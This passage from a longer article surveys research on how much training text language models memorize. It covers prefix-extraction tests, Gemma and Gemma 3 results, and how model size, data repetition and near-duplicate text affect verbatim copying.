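Prefix tests don't set a strict limit on what an attacker without the training data could extract, although Nasr and colleagues describe them as an upper bound. That description is a reasonable guide to the advantage of knowing the prefix, but repeated sampling can recover passages that a single greedy attempt misses. Satvaty and colleagues also note that, in Nasr's comparison on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, an attacker could extract some sequences that failed the prefix test.

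### An average says little about a single book

A novel of 200,000 tokens would make up about 0.00003% of PaLM's training data. The model could memorize all of it without visibly changing the overall rate of 2.4%, and a random sample of passages would probably include none from the book. An author who wants to know whether a model has memorized a particular work needs a test of that work.

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study tested 50 books in 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their 2026 study set a separate threshold for each book, using a comparable document that the model had not seen in training. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the threshold probabilities for a 50-token suffix ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. These correspond to an average of roughly 29% to 38% per token, which is high for 50 consecutive tokens of a novel. By this standard, 68.5% of *The Da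 Vinci Code* supported a claim of memorization.

In practice, only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. A passage with a probability just above a threshold of 10⁻²⁷ would take about 10²⁷ queries on average. For a 99% chance of success within 100,000 queries, the probability per query must be about 1 in 22,000, or an average of about 82% per token. The 12.3% is therefore more relevant than the 68.5% to whether someone could extract the text, although the 68.5% is more relevant to whether the model contains it.

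Neither figure measures how much of the novel's text PaLM had memorized. Similarly, when lawyers cite his GPT-2 results in disputes about newer systems, Carlini advises them to study the model in question.

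## 2023 to 2026: whether size and repetition still matter in later models

In later studies, larger models of the same family still memorize more, and much of the copied text still occurs many times in the training data. But the amount memorized can vary more among models of the same size than between small and large models of one family. Google's tests after PaLM show how hard such comparisons are.

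### Gemma: one test, two results

In 2024 Google released Gemma, a family of open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. To test memorization, the developers sampled 10,000 documents from each collection in the training data, prompted the models with 50-token prefixes, and counted exact matches with the 50-token suffixes (Google DeepMind, *Gemma*, 2024). They compared Gemma with the PaLM and PaLM 2 models closest to it in size. The closest PaLM to the larger Gemma has 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't involve the model behind the 2.4% figure.

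Gemma's memorization rate was much lower than PaLM's on text from the training data that PaLM and PaLM 2 shared. The rate was comparable to PaLM's when Gemma's developers estimated it over the model's whole training set, and they considered this estimate more reliable.

Google compared PaLM 2 with PaLM on text that both had trained on. The same passages are a poor test of Gemma, because its training data overlaps less with that of the PaLM models and a model can't memorize text it didn't train on. If a model reproduces 2% of the passages it trained on and none of the others, but only a quarter of the test passages were in its training data, the test gives 0.5%. The number of times a passage is repeated may also differ between the training sets, as it may have for OPT.

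Testing each model on its own data avoids this problem, but then a difference in rates may come from the text instead of the model. Models with equal rates can also differ in how much text they memorize. The larger Gemma was trained on 6 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as PaLM. If most of those tokens were distinct, Gemma could reproduce almost eight times as much text at the same rate.

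### Gemma 3: lower rates and little difference between sizes

Google again used 50-token prefixes and suffixes to test memorization in Gemma 3, which has versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), these models memorized much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The 1-billion-parameter version memorized the least, and the other three differed only marginally.

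Unlike PaLM's three sizes, these models trained on different amounts of data (2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens, from smallest to largest), which weakens this evidence against an effect of size. The 27-billion-parameter model had 3.5 times as much text to memorize as the 4-billion-parameter model. It reproduced about the same share of its text, so it may have memorized considerably more in total.

Google also trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns to give a high probability to the token that came next in the document. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to a range of possible next tokens, of which Google sampled 256 at each position. This might reduce exact copying, because the model learns plausible alternatives as well as the original wording. But Google also changed the mix of training data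 and filtered it to reduce recitation. It did not test these changes separately, so the cause of the lower rates is unknown.

The exact rate probably exaggerates the improvement. In both reports, Google also counted near-copies, which could differ from the true suffix by up to 10%. Including them raised the count by about 50% for the first Gemma. For Gemma 3, near-copies outnumbered exact copies by about 24 to 1. Exact copies therefore made up about two thirds of the copied text in the first Gemma but only about 4% in Gemma 3. If the two families had copied equally often, counting both exact and near-copies, Gemma 3's exact rate would still have been about 16 times lower.

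Google checked the models' memorized outputs with a tool that flags possible personal information. The tool flagged some outputs from the first Gemma, though none at the highest severity, and it flagged no outputs from Gemma 3.

### Size within and between model families

Researchers can study the effect of size more closely in models whose training data is public. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families, using greedy decoding with 32-token prefixes and suffixes. They drew 300,000 sequences from each kind of text in a family's training data, such as code, web pages or scientific papers, so the sample gives rare and common kinds equal weight instead of matching their shares of the training data.

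They found that the memorization rate rose almost log-linearly with size. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales, so a straight line means a fixed percentage increase per doubling, whereas Carlini and colleagues found a fixed increase in percentage points. The last column below is calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues give for the smallest and largest models in five of the families:

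| Family | Parameters | Memorized sequences | Average rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 12 billion | 2,278 to 10,647 | 28% |
| OLMo 1 | 1 to 7 billion | 5,785 to 11,287 | 27% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 39,219 to 96,284 | 20% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 22,855 to 31,365 | 16% |
| StarCoder | 1 to 7 billion | 426,831 to 524,708 | 8% |

Memorization rose less steadily with model size than the averages suggest. In Pythia, the count more than doubled between 160 and 410 million parameters but rose by only 1% between 6.9 and 12 billion. Unequal amounts of training data might explain this for Gemma 3 but not for Pythia, whose models all trained on the same data. One possibility is that the larger Pythia models had already memorized most of the easily memorized text in the sample.

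The effect of model size depends on the kind of text. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, the number of memorized sequences rose fourfold for the code site GitHub, from 2,082 to 8,380, and 28-fold for general web pages, from 51 to 1,427. Code still supplied 79% of the memorized sequences in the largest model, so an overall rate mostly reflects code and understates how much size affects ordinary prose.

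The differences between families are much larger, up to a factor of 100. StarCoder had the highest rate, nearly 10%, and OLMo 1 had the lowest. StarCoder trained only on code, which is often repetitive, and a 32-token continuation in code is easier to guess than 50 tokens of prose. Some of its matches may therefore be good predictions rather than memorized text. But families also differ on similar text. On 300,000 sequences from a code collection that both OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 used, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 1 model reproduced 3,952 and the OLMo 2 model of the same size reproduced 13,729.

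Newer models don't always have higher memorization rates. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. OLMo 3's heavy deduplication may also have contributed. The researchers also sampled different kinds of text for the two families, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

### An experiment with up to 405 billion parameters

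None of those models is close in size to PaLM's largest version. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested larger models by continuing the training of existing ones, from TinyLlama, with 1 billion parameters, to Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. They chose long Wikipedia articles and divided them into four groups of 200. The models trained on one group once, another four times and a third six times. They did not train on the fourth group, which served as a control.

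The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens of the training sequence exactly:

| Models | Articles reproduced after six passes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 billion parameters | under 1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67% |

The 70-billion-parameter models also reproduced about 5% of the articles they had trained on only once in the experiment. Singh and colleagues call this catastrophic memorization and suggest that deduplication may not protect private or copyrighted text in models above a certain size.

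An exact-match test can make a gradual improvement look sudden, so the jump from under 1% to 47% may not reflect a threshold. If every token has the same independent chance of being correct, a model needs about 91% accuracy per token to reproduce 1% of 50-token endings, 98.5% to reproduce 47%, and 99.2% to reproduce 67%. A rise of seven or eight percentage points in per-token accuracy would therefore be enough to move a model from 1% to 47% or 67%.

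The conditions also favoured memorization. If each article filled one training example, the repeated articles made up about a third of the text in the last 50 training steps, a far larger share than any article would have in ordinary training. The test followed immediately, and the prompts were probably much longer than PaLM's 50 tokens, since the articles had at least 2,048. Wikipedia was part of Llama 3.1's original training data, so even the articles shown once in the experiment were not new to the model. The 5% result therefore doesn't show that a model of this size memorizes text it has seen only once.

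The 405-billion-parameter model had already memorized over 10% of the control articles before the experiment, while the smaller Llama 3.1 models had memorized hardly any. This supports an effect of size under ordinary training conditions. But the 405-billion model memorized new articles more slowly than the 70-billion models did. Singh and colleagues think this is probably because they used the same training settings for every model, and a model this large may need different ones. They also ran the experiment only once at this size, versus three times at 70 billion. The shared settings could have affected the smaller models too, so the exact gap between 13 and 70 billion parameters is uncertain.

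Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective. The model doesn't learn to predict those tokens, so it has to guess them when reproducing the passage. Memorization in the 70-billion-parameter models fell to about the level of the control articles, and the 405-billion-parameter model showed only a small increase. A larger model can memorize more, but how much it memorizes depends on how its developers train it.

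### How much repetition a model needs

In 2024, Huang and colleagues traced 94% of the passages memorized by the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to repetition that remained in its training data after deduplication.

Huang and colleagues also tested size and repetition together. They inserted new passages into the training data 40 times for a 160-million-parameter model and 20 times for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The larger model memorized longer stretches after half as many repetitions. The repetition needed for memorization therefore depends on model size, so a duplication count that is harmless in a small model may lead to memorization in a large one.

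The effect of repetition depends on the text. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of their passages into random order, the models generally memorized shorter stretches, even though each passage occurred just as often. Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update, also mattered. After a single exposure, models reproduced less when the batch was larger, since each passage then contributes less to the update. Singh and colleagues used batches of 128 examples, while Pythia's original training used 1,024, which is another reason their experiment may overstate memorization from a single pass.

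Barmina and colleagues provide newer evidence from three models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish, and OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters. The researchers sampled outputs of up to 256 tokens and looked for stretches of at least 50 tokens that occurred anywhere in the training data. This is a looser standard than the complete copies discussed earlier, and the rates are correspondingly higher:

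| Prompt | Outputs containing a copied stretch |
|---|---|
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| New sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% comes from OLMo 3, whose longest copied passages were mostly coding exercises and other code.

The researchers also counted how often the first 50 tokens of each copied stretch occurred in the training data. Depending on the prompt, the median was 10 to 149 occurrences in Comma's English collection, 18 to 71 in OLMo 3's and 4 to 5 in the Danish one. These counts cover only text that the models copied. Estimating how likely a passage with a given number of copies is to be memorized would also require counting the passages that the models failed to reproduce.

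When the prompt was a prefix from a training document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs contained that document's true 50-token continuation. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so a standard prefix test would have missed it.

The study also complicates the view that models need repetition to memorize text. When Comma was given prefixes from its training data, 5.1% of its outputs contained a long stretch that occurred only once in that data. These were more than a third of the outputs with any long copied stretch. However, Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, so it saw even passages with a single copy more than four times on average. A long stretch can also occur only once as a whole while most of it, or a slightly different version, appears elsewhere in the data.

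### Do near-copies act as repeats?

Exact counts miss some repetition. In Huang's study, 6% of memorized passages seemed rare, but 21% of those were variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. These variants made up only about 1% of all the passages the model had memorized.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* whether documents with the same meaning have the same effect on training. They took 1,000 web texts and made altered versions by changing characters, deleting words, changing capitalization or translating them into Chinese, French or German. They calculated the gradient of each version, the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. If two documents have similar gradients, the model learns much the same thing from both.

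In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. The gradient for an altered text was often no more similar to the original's than the gradient for an unrelated English text was. In more capable models, a text and its altered versions had increasingly similar gradients, even across languages. The same training data can therefore act as if it were more repetitive as the model improves, even when no copies are added.

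Kazdan and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent documents. Let n be the number of documents seen in training, K the number of distinct meanings among them, all equally common, and ρ the similarity between the gradients of two versions with the same meaning. Then

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

A million documents that express 100,000 distinct meanings are equivalent to about 500,000 independent documents if ρ is 0.1. If a more capable model has a ρ of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 167,000.

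The researchers also trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on limited sets of documents, so that documents recurred during training. The repetition hardly affected how well the smallest models predicted text, but it did more harm as model size increased. They used exact copies because models of that size can't yet detect that differently worded documents mean the same thing. The evidence on rewordings therefore comes only from the gradients.

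Neither experiment measured verbatim copying, which depends more on wording than on meaning. A French translation may teach a model the facts in an English article without making its English sentences easier to reproduce. A copy with one changed date still reinforces the original wording, because almost every token is the same. The earlier estimate by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, about 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy, is more relevant to such copies. It is still unknown whether that figure rises with model size.

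In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "redundancy" to mean how predictable a passage's tokens are, rather than how many similar passages the training data contains. They divided passages into memorized and non-memorized groups according to how much of the wording Pythia reproduced. Within the memorized group of the 12-billion-parameter model, the average overlap rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions rose from 0 to 60. Because the passages were already sorted by the outcome, this comparison leaves out any passage that repetition moved from one group to the other, so the small rise doesn't show that repetition matters little.
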